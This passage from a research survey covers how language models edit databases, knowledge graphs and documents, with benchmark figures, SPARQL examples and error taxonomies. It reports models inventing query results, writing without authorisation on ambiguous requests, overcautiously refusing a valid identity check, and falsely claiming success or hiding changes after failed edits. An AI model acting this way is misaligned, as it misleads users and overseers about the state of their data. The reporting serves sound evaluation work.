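DeepSeek-V3 also made up query results. In 44.28% of its dialogues, it wrote a query and then invented the result without waiting for the database. In one dialogue, it told a bowler that it had verified their identity under number 14, but the database listed them under number 8. Any write based on that number would have gone to somebody else's record. GPT-4o did this in only 0.09% of its dialogues, so the fault is specific to particular models. A harness could also block it.

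A task can fail without damaging the database. In one example, the model refused to accept an employee number as proof of identity and ended the conversation without writing anything to it. The all-or-nothing score does not reflect that the user can recover from such a refusal by trying again.

*Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but tests no newer models. Its benchmark, DBLifeBench, covers a database administrator's work from design to maintenance. The part on turning requests into SQL includes some UPDATE and DELETE commands among many SELECTs, again without separate scores. GPT-4o scored highest on this part, at 56.19%, while SQLCoder, a model trained specifically for SQL, scored 24.64%. GPT-4o did better at repairing a faulty command when it had the error message, scoring 68.39% with one attempt and 72.17% with several. Such repair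 only helps with commands that fail to run, because a valid command that changes the wrong row produces no error message.

### Ambiguous requests and clarifying questions

Ambiguous requests make BIRD-INTERACT, the benchmark by Huo and colleagues, harder. A task may mention "elderly people" without giving an age, or use a term that the documentation doesn't define. The full set has 600 tasks with an average of 3.89 ambiguities each. Each task has two parts. The second part can depend on changes made in the first and begins only if the first succeeds.

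The headline result is that GPT-5, the best performer, completed only 17.00% of the tasks. Most of them, however, are questions of business analysis. The other 190 concern data management, which covers inserting, updating and deleting data as well as changing the structure of tables. On these the models did far better:

| Model | First part, guided conversation | First part, free choice of actions | Both parts, free choice of actions |
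|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.40% | 58.42% | 30.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.98% | 53.68% | 22.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 33.86% | 41.58% | 16.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.62% | 41.58% | 20.00% |
| o3-mini | 37.57% | 36.32% | 14.21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 33.86% | 31.58% | 5.26% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-480B | 34.39% | 24.74% | 4.74% |

With free choice of actions, GPT-5 scored 15.61% on the first part of the analysis tasks, compared with 58.42% for data management. Huo and colleagues attribute the difference to data management following standard patterns, while analysis depends on the logic of the particular business. The 17.00% figure therefore understates how often GPT-5 could edit a database correctly. But GPT-5 completed only about half of the data-management tasks whose first part it got right (last column), which is a reason for caution about longer conversations.

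In the guided conversation, the model can ask a limited number of questions and then submits its SQL, with one chance to correct it. When the model chooses its own actions, it can also inspect the database, read documentation and try out commands until it has used up a budget. GPT-5 more than doubled its score when it could choose its own actions, while Qwen-3-Coder did worse. The researchers kept the budgets tight on purpose and describe the setting as a stress test, so the same models might do better with larger budgets.

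A further experiment suggests that GPT-5's trouble in the guided conversation was with asking questions rather than writing SQL. Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying dialogues that Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini had conducted, and let it write only the final SQL. Its success rate rose significantly with either set of dialogues. In a separate test on a smaller set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved steadily as the researchers allowed it more turns. Both results cover analysis as well as data management, so they do not show how much edits alone benefited.

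These experiments rely on a simulated user, which can distort the results. If the simulated user gives away the answer, a model seems better at asking questions than it is. Huo and colleagues found that when a model asked for something it should not be told, up to 67.4% of ordinary simulators' responses were inappropriate. Their own simulator, which sorts each question into one of three types before answering, cut the rate to as little as 2.7%. When human experts took the user's place in 100 tasks, the seven models' success rates correlated well but not perfectly with their success rates with the simulator (0.84). Real users are also less patient than simulated ones, and some don't know the answer to the model's question.

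Newer models still act on unclear requests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the unauthorised writes occurred in ambiguous tasks, where the models should have asked first.

Asking the user about everything would be tiresome and is often unnecessary, as with "Ana" in the Lisbon lab example. A question is worth the user's time if the graph and the conversation leave two readings of the request that would lead to different edits.

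### From tables to graphs

The database results are the best available guide to graph edits, but they are imperfect, partly because the models tested are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The percentages are most useful for showing where the difficulties lay, and current models would probably score higher on the same tasks.

The difficulties that come from conversation should carry over from databases to knowledge graphs. Whether the facts are in tables or triples, a model has to work out what a user means by "took over", decide whether to ask for clarification, look up the current record and remember what it changed two turns ago. There is also no reason to expect a model that gives different results on repeated attempts at a database task to be consistent on a graph.

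Updates work differently in SQL tables and RDF graphs. In a table with one column for the director, an UPDATE overwrites the old name, so the lab cannot end up with two directors by accident. In an RDF graph, INSERT adds the new triple and keeps the old one unless the request also deletes it. The correct edit here is to keep both directors with their dates. A graph makes this easier, but success with UPDATE in SQL is weak evidence that a model can identify it as the correct edit.

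Finding the right place for a fact can also be harder in a graph than in a relational database. DySQL-Bench gives the model a description of every table and column in a modest database, whereas a model editing Wikidata has to search for the right property among thousands and for the identifiers of the entities. A well-designed database's tables restrict many of these choices in advance.

In the closest test of this skill with a fairly recent model, by Zaporojets and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recovered 12.7% of the required triples. The model was given a passage of text and also had to work out which facts were missing from the graph. A user who asks for a new director has already identified the fact to change, so the rate for conversational edits should be higher, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

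## Wrong entity, wrong property, wrong operation

A model can write a valid command that makes the wrong edit. *Assessing SPARQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models of the time had no trouble fixing basic syntax errors in queries but sometimes struggled to write queries with the right meaning. Existing classifications of faulty queries, such as the one in *Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025), include wrong or missing entities and properties. An edit can also perform the wrong operation.

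To show these errors in SPARQL Update, the Lisbon lab's graph needs a place for dates. Below, each term of office has its own identifier, and Paulo Nunes, another invented director, served before Ana Reis:

```
:LisbonLab :directorship :term1 , :term2 .
:term1 :holder :PauloNunes ; :start "2012" ; :end "2019" .
:term2 :holder :AnaReis ; :start "2019" .
```

A comma adds another value, and a semicolon adds another fact about the same subject. For "Marta Sousa took over from Ana in March", the right edit ends Ana's term, adds one for Marta and removes nothing:

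```
INSERT DATA {
  :term2 :end "2026-03" .
  :LisbonLab :directorship :term3 .
  :term3 :holder :MartaSousa ; :start "2026-03" .
}
```

The edit can go wrong in at least seven ways, and researchers have measured only some of them:

| Error | Result in the example | Published frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The end date goes to the chemist Ana Lopes | For customer records and office tasks |
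| Duplicate entity | Marta gets a new entry although "M. Sousa" exists | None, only cases |
| Wrong property | Marta becomes "manager" instead of "director" | For queries, not edits |
| Missing date or source | Marta's term has no start date | For models' summaries of queries |
| Overwriting | Marta's name replaces Ana's in the 2019 term | None |
| Deletion instead of an end date | Ana's term disappears | None |
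| Half-done edit | Marta's term begins but Ana's never ends | None |

### The wrong Ana and the second Marta

Whether a model edits the wrong Ana depends heavily on what its search tool returns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave models requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations fitted that name. The models could not know which one the user meant, so acting without a question was a guess. They guessed this often:

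| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models opened the second record whenever the tool's output mentioned it. When the output didn't mention it, they acted about as often as when only one record existed. A better model would not solve this, because if everything it can read is the same for a store with one Ana and a store with two, it will act without asking equally often in both.

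These figures are not error rates, because a guess can be right. To count wrong edits, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first and hid the real one, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. Some real tools also hide matches. In a sample of tools for AI agents, about two in five of those that limit the number of results didn't indicate when more existed. Nearly all of them allowed at least ten results, so a search at the institute would show both Anas. A common name in Wikidata, however, could easily fill the list.

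Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five models on 60 constructed office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" or rescheduling a meeting. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking, they applied it to the wrong person or item in 24–26% of runs. About a third of these errors came from five tasks that had no single right answer. The error rate was 20% where two people or objects shared a name, and 90–100% where the right calendar event depended on its date.

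Letting the models ask or hold back removed the wrong-entity errors, but the share of tasks they completed fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 26% with another. The models had found the right answer for most of the tasks they no longer completed when they were made to choose.

The evidence on duplicate entities consists of cases and practitioners' warnings, such as De Dauw's. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of company workflows, describes models that created a new knowledge-base article instead of updating an existing one. It also reports that models may switch to creating a record when an update fails. For example, if an update to "M. Sousa" failed, a model might add "Marta Sousa" as a new person.

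A lost reply can also lead to a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts in which the server completes an action but its response never reaches the model. If the model then repeats its request to create Marta, it may create two entries for her. Her publications could be attached to one and her directorship to the other, so looking up either entry would return only part of the institute's information about her.

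### Properties that nearly fit and identifiers from memory

A model that chooses a property by its name alone can choose the wrong one. Wikidata's "director" property (P57) is for films, plays and similar works, so the head of the Lisbon lab belongs under "director / manager" (P1037). Formal constraints can catch the use of P57 here because a laboratory is the wrong type of subject for it. But if both "manager" and "director" are allowed for laboratories, constraints won't catch a model that uses "manager" where the institute uses "director". The new fact would look reasonable to a reader, but a query for the lab's director would not find it.

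De Dauw gives no figures for mismatched properties, and the available figures are for queries. *SAGA* (2026) classifies 111 incorrect Wikidata queries written by SPINACH, an agent that answers questions from the graph. In 37% of them the property did not suit the entity's type, in 33% the search had returned the wrong entity, and in 30% the query had the wrong structure. These are shares of the failures, not error rates. None of the categories covers a property that suits the entity's type but has the wrong meaning, like "manager" here.

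Models sometimes choose the wrong entity or property because they write identifiers they remember from training. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* by disguising the identifiers. They asked 11 open-weight models to write queries for questions such as "Who developed Skype?" One version of the prompt gave Wikidata's identifiers for Skype and for "developer". Another replaced them with random numbers, kg:6211 and kg:1548, and did not mention Wikidata.

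The models sometimes wrote Wikidata's identifiers anyway. The paper's error table lists rates of 8–32%, depending on the model, for a popular set of questions and 0–16% for a rarely used set. The table does not make clear which queries the percentages cover, so they are better evidence that models recall identifiers than of how often this happens.

The models also recalled identifiers poorly. Mistral-Large, the best model, answered 30 of 471 popular questions correctly with no identifiers in the prompt, and 279 of 460 when the prompt included the right ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no search tool, so a current assistant that looks up identifiers should do much better.

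Recalling identifiers from memory is riskier in a private graph, where a remembered identifier can be valid but refer to something else. Q191 is Estonia in Wikidata but the Royal Library of Belgium in De Dauw's demonstration wiki. A model that relied on memory to record Estonia as a laboratory's country could enter Q191 and link the laboratory to the library instead.

Even with the right entity and property, the model may leave out a date or source. A user needs the start date of Marta's term to work out who directed the lab in April 2026, and a source to check the claim later. There is no published rate for either omission in edits, but *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) found that models often left out years when they summarised graph queries in one sentence. Missing years accounted for more than four-fifths of the incorrect summaries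 by DeepSeek's reasoning model and more than half of those by o1-preview and o3-mini. A user who relies on such a summary to approve an edit may not notice that the edit is also missing a date.

### Adding, changing and deleting

A model that treats "took over" as a replacement might write:

```
DELETE { :term2 :holder :AnaReis }
INSERT { :term2 :holder :MartaSousa }
WHERE  { :term2 :holder :AnaReis }
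```

This erases Ana's directorship and falsely records Marta as director since 2019, because the start date belongs to :term2.

A deletion can remove far more. In the next command, the words that begin with a question mark are variables:

```
DELETE WHERE { :LisbonLab :directorship ?term . ?term ?property ?value }
```

Under W3C's draft standard, the store finds every match for the pattern and removes all the matching triples. Here ?term matches both :term1 and :term2, so the command removes Paulo Nunes as well as Ana Reis. One of the draft's examples removes every fact about anyone with the given name Fred. The same command with "Ana" would remove every fact about both the director and the chemist. Writing :term2 in place of ?term would keep Nunes but still delete the record of Reis's seven years in the post.

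An end date avoids this loss. Zaporojets and colleagues also mark expired facts as deprecated in their Wikidata benchmark rather than removing them. GPT-5.1 had to identify outdated triples from passages of text, which is harder than following a user's request. It found 12.5% of them when it relied on retrieved entries, and only 37.6% when the researchers put the outdated triples in its prompt. The benchmark cannot show how often models delete a fact that needs an end date, because it groups facts that Wikidata's editors removed with facts they marked as no longer valid.

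Adding a triple deletes no existing data, and anyone who knows which triple is new can remove it. A reviewer can read the new fact in the diff, but the diff doesn't show what should have been added with it, such as Ana's end date, or that "M. Sousa" already has an entry. A duplicate is therefore harder to notice than a false statement.

A change overwrites the old value, though the diff shows both values. The reviewer would see Marta's name replace Ana's and might well approve, since that is roughly what the user asked for. The year 2019 would not appear in the diff because it has not changed, even though the edit has made it false.

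A mistaken deletion destroys the most information. A diff that lists the deleted triples, and not just the one-line command, makes the mistake obvious before the commit. After the commit, a reader of the lab's entry has no reason to suspect that the lab once had other directors.

Whether anyone can recover the deleted facts depends on the store. A wiki keeps old versions, so users can undo each edit from the page history. SPARQL Update defines deletion only as removing triples from the graph, so any history has to come from the store's other features. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested small open models on ordinary databases. With default settings, protected rows were permanently lost in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The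 comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL because the researchers had cleared the log that might have restored its data. In more than half of all trials with a loss, only a backup copy was lost.

### When "success" means nothing happened

Suppose the model forgets that this graph stores terms of office and tries to delete a direct link between the lab and Ana:

```
DELETE WHERE { :LisbonLab :director :AnaReis }
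```

The graph contains no such triple. According to W3C's draft, deleting absent triples "will have no effect and will result in success". The model then adds Marta but misspells her identifier:

```
INSERT DATA {
  :LisbonLab :directorship :term3 .
  :term3 :holder :MartaSouza ; :start "2026-03" .
}
```

Inserting :MartaSouza as the lab's director also succeeds. The draft defines the result of an insertion as the union of the old triples and the new ones, and does not include a check that :MartaSouza already exists. In RDF, using an identifier in a triple is enough to add it to the graph, so the lab now has a director with no name, email address or publications. A store may check the result for consistency and return an error, but the draft does not require it to. In Wikidata, where identifiers are numbers, a mistyped one would usually belong to an unrelated entity.

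*SPARQL-LLM* (2025) counted three queries with wrongly encoded identifiers, in one case because of the dash in "1992–2006". Such an identifier matches nothing in a query, and an empty result already signals a problem, as *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) points out. But inserting the identifier creates a new entity, and the store reports success.

An edit can also be half done although every part of it succeeds:

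```
INSERT { ?term :end "2026-03" }
WHERE  { :LisbonLab :directorship ?term . ?term :holder :AnaLopes } ;
INSERT DATA {
  :LisbonLab :directorship :term3 .
  :term3 :holder :MartaSousa ; :start "2026-03" .
}
```

Ana Lopes never directed the Lisbon lab, so the first part of the request changes nothing. The second part adds Marta, which leaves the lab with two current directors. W3C recommends that a request take effect completely or not at all, but this does not help here because neither part failed. Tools that add one statement per call lack even that protection, since a later call can fail after an earlier one has changed the graph.

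In all these cases the model receives a success message and can easily report, "Done, Marta Sousa is now director." *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often models claim success after failing a task, using 9,876 tau2-bench conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Models claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. The share of failures in which a model claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

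Advani identified the claims by their wording, and human labels agreed in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The method does not distinguish an edit that was never made from one that was made incorrectly. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3% of failures. This suggests checking helps, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

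A model may also fail to report a change. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials that caused it, mostly because the model had run out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports that the models did write missed or denied the change. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose model turned error messages into plausible content for the user. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the system's silent failures, while its automated tests mostly continued to pass. That percentage comes from one system and may not apply elsewhere.

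Software can look for false claims in the text of a conversation, but not very precisely. When Advani's best simple classifier flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Reading the stored state back is more direct. For the Lisbon lab, the harness could run this query after the edit:

```
SELECT ?term ?person ?name ?start ?end
WHERE {
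  :LisbonLab :directorship ?term .
  ?term :holder ?person .
  OPTIONAL { ?person :name ?name }
  OPTIONAL { ?term :start ?start }
  OPTIONAL { ?term :end ?end }
}
```

OPTIONAL keeps a row in the results even if a detail is missing. If everyone in the institute's graph has a name, the query returns this after the failed deletion and the misspelled insertion:

| Term | Person | Name | Start | End |
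|---|---|---|---|---|
| :term1 | :PauloNunes | Paulo Nunes | 2012 | 2019 |
| :term2 | :AnaReis | Ana Reis | 2019 | |
| :term3 | :MartaSouza | | 2026-03 | |

Ana's missing end date and the new director's missing name reveal the two errors. The query reveals them because it starts from the lab rather than from the model's command. A query that checked only whether :MartaSouza holds :term3 would return "yes" and seem to confirm the edit.

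Reading back an edit can mislead if the store is slow to show changes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* lists this "delayed visibility" as a separate kind of failure, and W3C's draft does not assume that a query service offers exactly the same content as the store behind the update service. A model that sees the old state and retries immediately could create Marta a second time, so it should wait and read again first. The query above also cannot show that she was already in the graph as "M. Sousa". Finding that entry requires a search for her surname, preferably before the edit.

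## Changes nobody asked for

An edit can make the change a user wanted and still damage another part of the document. Suppose the user at the research institute asks a model to name Marta Sousa as director in the staff handbook. The new version has the right director, but it also gives staff 22 days of leave instead of 25. The request had nothing to do with leave, so the user is unlikely to check that page.

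### Rewriting and patching

The risk of an unrequested change depends on how much text the model generates. A model that regenerates a whole file produces every line again, including the thousands of words that should stay the same. It generates those words one token at a time instead of copying them directly, so any token can come out different. With a patch, the model generates only the old words and their replacement.

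Suppose a model miscopies one token in 100,000, and the errors are independent. If it reproduces a 40,000-token handbook to make an edit, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − 0.00001)^40,000, or about 67%. If it writes a 40-token patch instead, the chance of no error is 99.96%. An error in the old text that the patch quotes usually does no harm, because the patch then doesn't match the handbook and fails.

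A SPARQL Update request, like a patch, specifies only the triples to insert or delete. The model does not read or write the rest of the graph, so it cannot garble those triples. A pattern that is too broad can still remove unrelated facts, like the command that deleted Paulo Nunes along with Ana Reis. If the institute keeps its graph as a text file and lets the model rewrite the file, the model could garble any triple in it.

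*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that edits a single line of an AI-drafted paper and keeps the change only if the paper still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. In a stress test, this method scored 1.00 for preserving the rest of the text, compared with 0.00 for rewriting the whole section. The test used ready-made patches on short articles, so the perfect score reflects the method's design, not a model's skill at writing patches. Readers also compared sixteen pairs of finished papers. When the facts had to stay fixed, they preferred the version with the small edit every time, although both versions had repaired the original fault.

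### The round-trip method

The largest test of how well models preserve documents is DELEGATE-52, which Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python code. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and distractor files with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the tasks do not require.

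Laban and colleagues pair every edit with its inverse to avoid the expense of writing a reference answer for each of the benchmark's 2,125 tasks. In one environment, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file has the same content as the original, so the researchers only have to compare those two.

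In symbols, a model M receives the original document s and a forward instruction x→, and produces the edited document t = M(s; x→). It then receives t and the inverse instruction x←, and produces a reconstruction ŝ = M(t; x←). Each instruction counts as one interaction, so a round trip takes two. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where ŝ_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips and sim is the purpose-built similarity measure for that domain. It runs from 0 to 1, and the paper reports it as a percentage.

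In the main experiment, each model made ten round trips, or twenty interactions, and each trip started from the files the previous one had produced. Every interaction was a new session in which the model saw the current files and one instruction, with no record of the original or of earlier edits. It had to write out the modified files without any tools.

A model that ignored every instruction would score 100%. To check whether models were ignoring instructions, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It found that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of all steps, and only part of it in 16.7% of all steps. Because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, the scores may be somewhat too high.

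The method also does not show which of the two edits caused an error, and a poor forward edit will score well if it is easy to undo. The score therefore measures how much content survives, not how well the model followed the instruction. Over a full round trip, the set of requested changes, D\*, is empty, so every difference between the first document and the last is unwanted. Within a single edit, it is harder to separate unrequested changes from requested changes made incorrectly. For example, if a model converts the accounts to euros and gets an amount wrong, the error is in a change the user requested.

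### What survived twenty interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models from six developers. These are the reconstruction scores for seven of them, averaged over the environments:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
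| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the first figure as the corruption of 25% of document content. This description is loose because the scoring programs weight some parts of a document more heavily than others, so a score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the sentences are wrong. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, a commentary on the paper, the software developer Julien Danjou more cautiously treats the figure as a proxy for cumulative drift, not a forecast for anyone's next edit.

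GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after twenty, so a short trial would have been a poor guide to these results.

The researchers consider a model ready for unsupervised work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after twenty interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) met it.

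Documents can lose points because content has disappeared or because it is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as the entries in a set of accounts, in 38 domains where such a count made sense. If the original has n_ref elements, the reconstruction has n_gen and the score is s, then

coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

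Suppose accounts with 100 entries come back with 95 entries and a score of 0.80. The total loss is 0.20, of which 0.05 is deletion and 0.15 is corruption.

Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method probably understates deletion, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged. A separate classification of individual failures, which does not depend on counting, found a smaller difference between models. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. On either measure, most of the stronger models' errors were in text that remained in the document. These errors can be harder to notice than deletions, because a reader may see that the handbook is shorter but has to know the leave policy to see that 25 has become 22.

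Image generators, which typically redraw the whole picture for each edit, did even worse. In a small version of the test with six photographs, the best of nine models scored 63.2% after two interactions, and none scored more than 30.4% after twenty. The image measure compares pixels and colours, so differences that a viewer might not mind also lower the score, and the results are hard to compare with those for text.

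### Size, distractors and tools

Longer documents suffered more. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on documents in five domains, such as calendars and playlists, which they could shorten by removing entries. They used the same editing instructions at every size and left out the distractor files:

| Document size | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4% | 89.9% |
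| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

After two interactions, document length made little difference, and the 6,000-token documents scored highest. The researchers estimate that each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 English words, which is short for a staff handbook. The individual figures are rough because there were only five documents at each size, but the trend is clear.

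Distractor files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score only from 94.3% to 94.7% after two interactions, but from 71.5% to 77.8% after twenty. GPT-5.2 gained 8.4 points by the end and GPT-4.1 only 2.8. An assistant that loads a folder of related documents before editing one of them may do slightly more damage with each edit, too little to show in a short test.

The most surprising result concerns tools. Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness with which they could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with it:

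| Model | Without tools, after 20 interactions | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The tools should have helped with distractors, since a model could choose which files to open and mostly left the irrelevant ones closed. But each use of a tool added to the conversation, so the models had to process two to five times as much input, and language models tend to get worse as their input grows.

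The harness had no tool for replacing a single passage. To change a file, a model could rewrite the whole file or write a Python program to change it. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in an online discussion of the paper that reading and writing whole files is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The usage figures support this objection. GPT-4.1 wrote out files directly for 75% of its edits and used code alone for 10%. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% and was among the models that the harness hurt least.

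The experiment hardly tested patches, so it is weak evidence against them. The tasks also did not suit patches. Splitting accounts by category, for example, requires rearranging the whole file, and the researchers had deliberately excluded tasks that a short program could complete. A request to replace the Lisbon lab's director is much better suited to a patch.

### Documents that resemble knowledge graphs

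Of the 52 domains, genealogy files, graph diagrams and database schemas are the closest to a knowledge graph, since all three record things and the links between them. The paper gives results for individual domains as score bands, not exact percentages. In their discussion, Laban and colleagues say that models do comparatively well on database schemas and Python.

The paper's examples of severe damage include a graph diagram of the architecture of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The diagram deteriorates over twenty interactions, as do a textile pattern and a 3D model of a palm tree. Danjou describes all three as ending in "garbled noise", with scores as low as 6%. These are examples the researchers picked, so they show how bad the damage can get but give little evidence of how common it is.

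The researchers also examined which features of a document helped GPT-5.2 preserve it in single round trips. The model did better on repetitive documents and worse on natural prose, though both effects were small, at about 0.26 standard deviations. A knowledge graph written out as text repeats the same properties line after line, so it should be among the easier documents.

The averages for broader categories are less encouraging. After one round trip, GPT-5.2 scored 97.3% on science and engineering documents but 91.5% on structured records, a category that includes accounts and is arguably the most similar to a graph's contents. The model scored lower only on everyday documents, at 89.9%. A model may not be able to rewrite a graph file safely, even if the file looks regular.

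### How errors accumulate

If each edit has a chance p of damaging something, and the edits are independent, the chance that a document is still clean after n edits is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each edit independently has a 2% chance of introducing an unrequested change. The chance that the document has no such changes is 82% after ten edits and 36% after fifty. Raising the latter to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per edit. A model can therefore look very reliable to someone who checks a single edit and still be unsuitable for maintaining a document over months.

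In real use, each edit starts from the text the last one left, so an error can carry into later work. If the handbook now gives staff 22 days of leave, a model that later writes a summary for new employees will repeat the figure. Errors can also make later tasks impossible. Among steps from DELEGATE-52 round trips that scored below 20%, the judge classified 8% as infeasible because earlier errors had ruined the content the instruction referred to.

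Most of the damage came from large, sudden losses. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's total loss and more than 80% of every other model's. Between critical failures, the models often restored the document almost perfectly. Isolated copying slips like those in the handbook calculation would produce steady, small losses, so they cannot be the main cause here. The stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer runs.

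The paper reports the share of runs with at least one critical failure at each stage. If every round trip carried the same independent risk as the first, that share would be 1 − (1 − q)^m after m round trips, where q is the share after the first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, q is 6.5%, which gives 1 − 0.935^10, or about 49%, after ten round trips. The observed share was 38.1%. The same calculation for three other models gives:

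| Model | After 1 round trip | After 6, observed | After 6, if independent | After 10, observed | After 10, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 32.1% | 33% | 38.1% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 43.9% | 59% | 49.7% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 47.2% | 59% | 55.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 61.4% | 62% | 71.5% | 80% |

All four models had fewer critical failures than expected if failures were independent across round trips. One likely reason is that some environments are much harder than others. Suppose half of them were perfectly safe and the other half carried a 13% risk of critical failure in each round trip. The share of runs with a critical failure would be 6.5% after the first trip and 38% after ten, which almost exactly matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The average risk per trip would fall only because the runs that had not yet failed would increasingly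 be the safe ones, while the risk in the hard half stayed at 13%.

This explanation fits the end of Gemini's record better than the middle. After six round trips, the observed share was 32.1%, closer to the 33% expected if failures were independent than to the 28% from the half-and-half model. Over those six trips, about 6% of the runs that had not yet had a critical failure had their first one in each trip, compared with only about 2% over the last four. GPT-5's results also matched the independent prediction for six trips and then fell below it.

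The timing probably reflects how the benchmark repeats its tasks. Environments have just under seven tasks on average, so by the seventh or eighth round trip most runs had used up their new tasks and begun to repeat old ones. In a separate experiment with one environment from each of 50 domains, repetition did much less harm than variety. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% after twenty interactions when it repeated a single task and its inverse, but 66.9% when it cycled through different tasks. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model settles into a stable cycle when it repeats a task, while each new kind of edit brings new kinds of error.

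Both causes probably contribute. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the gap was already wide after six trips, before much repetition, which suggests large differences between environments. A few hundred runs per model are too few to separate the two causes with confidence.

Neither explanation is very reassuring for users. Someone who keeps making new kinds of request may never benefit from repetition, in which case the first six round trips are a better guide than the last four. Someone with a difficult kind of document faces an above-average risk from the start, and that risk may not fall.

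Damage continued to build up when Laban and colleagues extended the test from 20 interactions to 100 by repeating the same tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% to 58.7%, and GPT-4.1's from 49.3% to 33.3%. The losses slowed but did not stop for any model.

The bursts of damage may be easier to notice in small edits than in large ones. When a model rearranges a whole set of accounts, nearly every line appears in the diff, and a corrupted amount is one change among hundreds. If the user asked to replace one director's name and the diff contains forty altered lines, the error is obvious. But a user who doesn't check the diff can still easily miss a single changed number, such as the days of leave.

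### What the scores say about editing today

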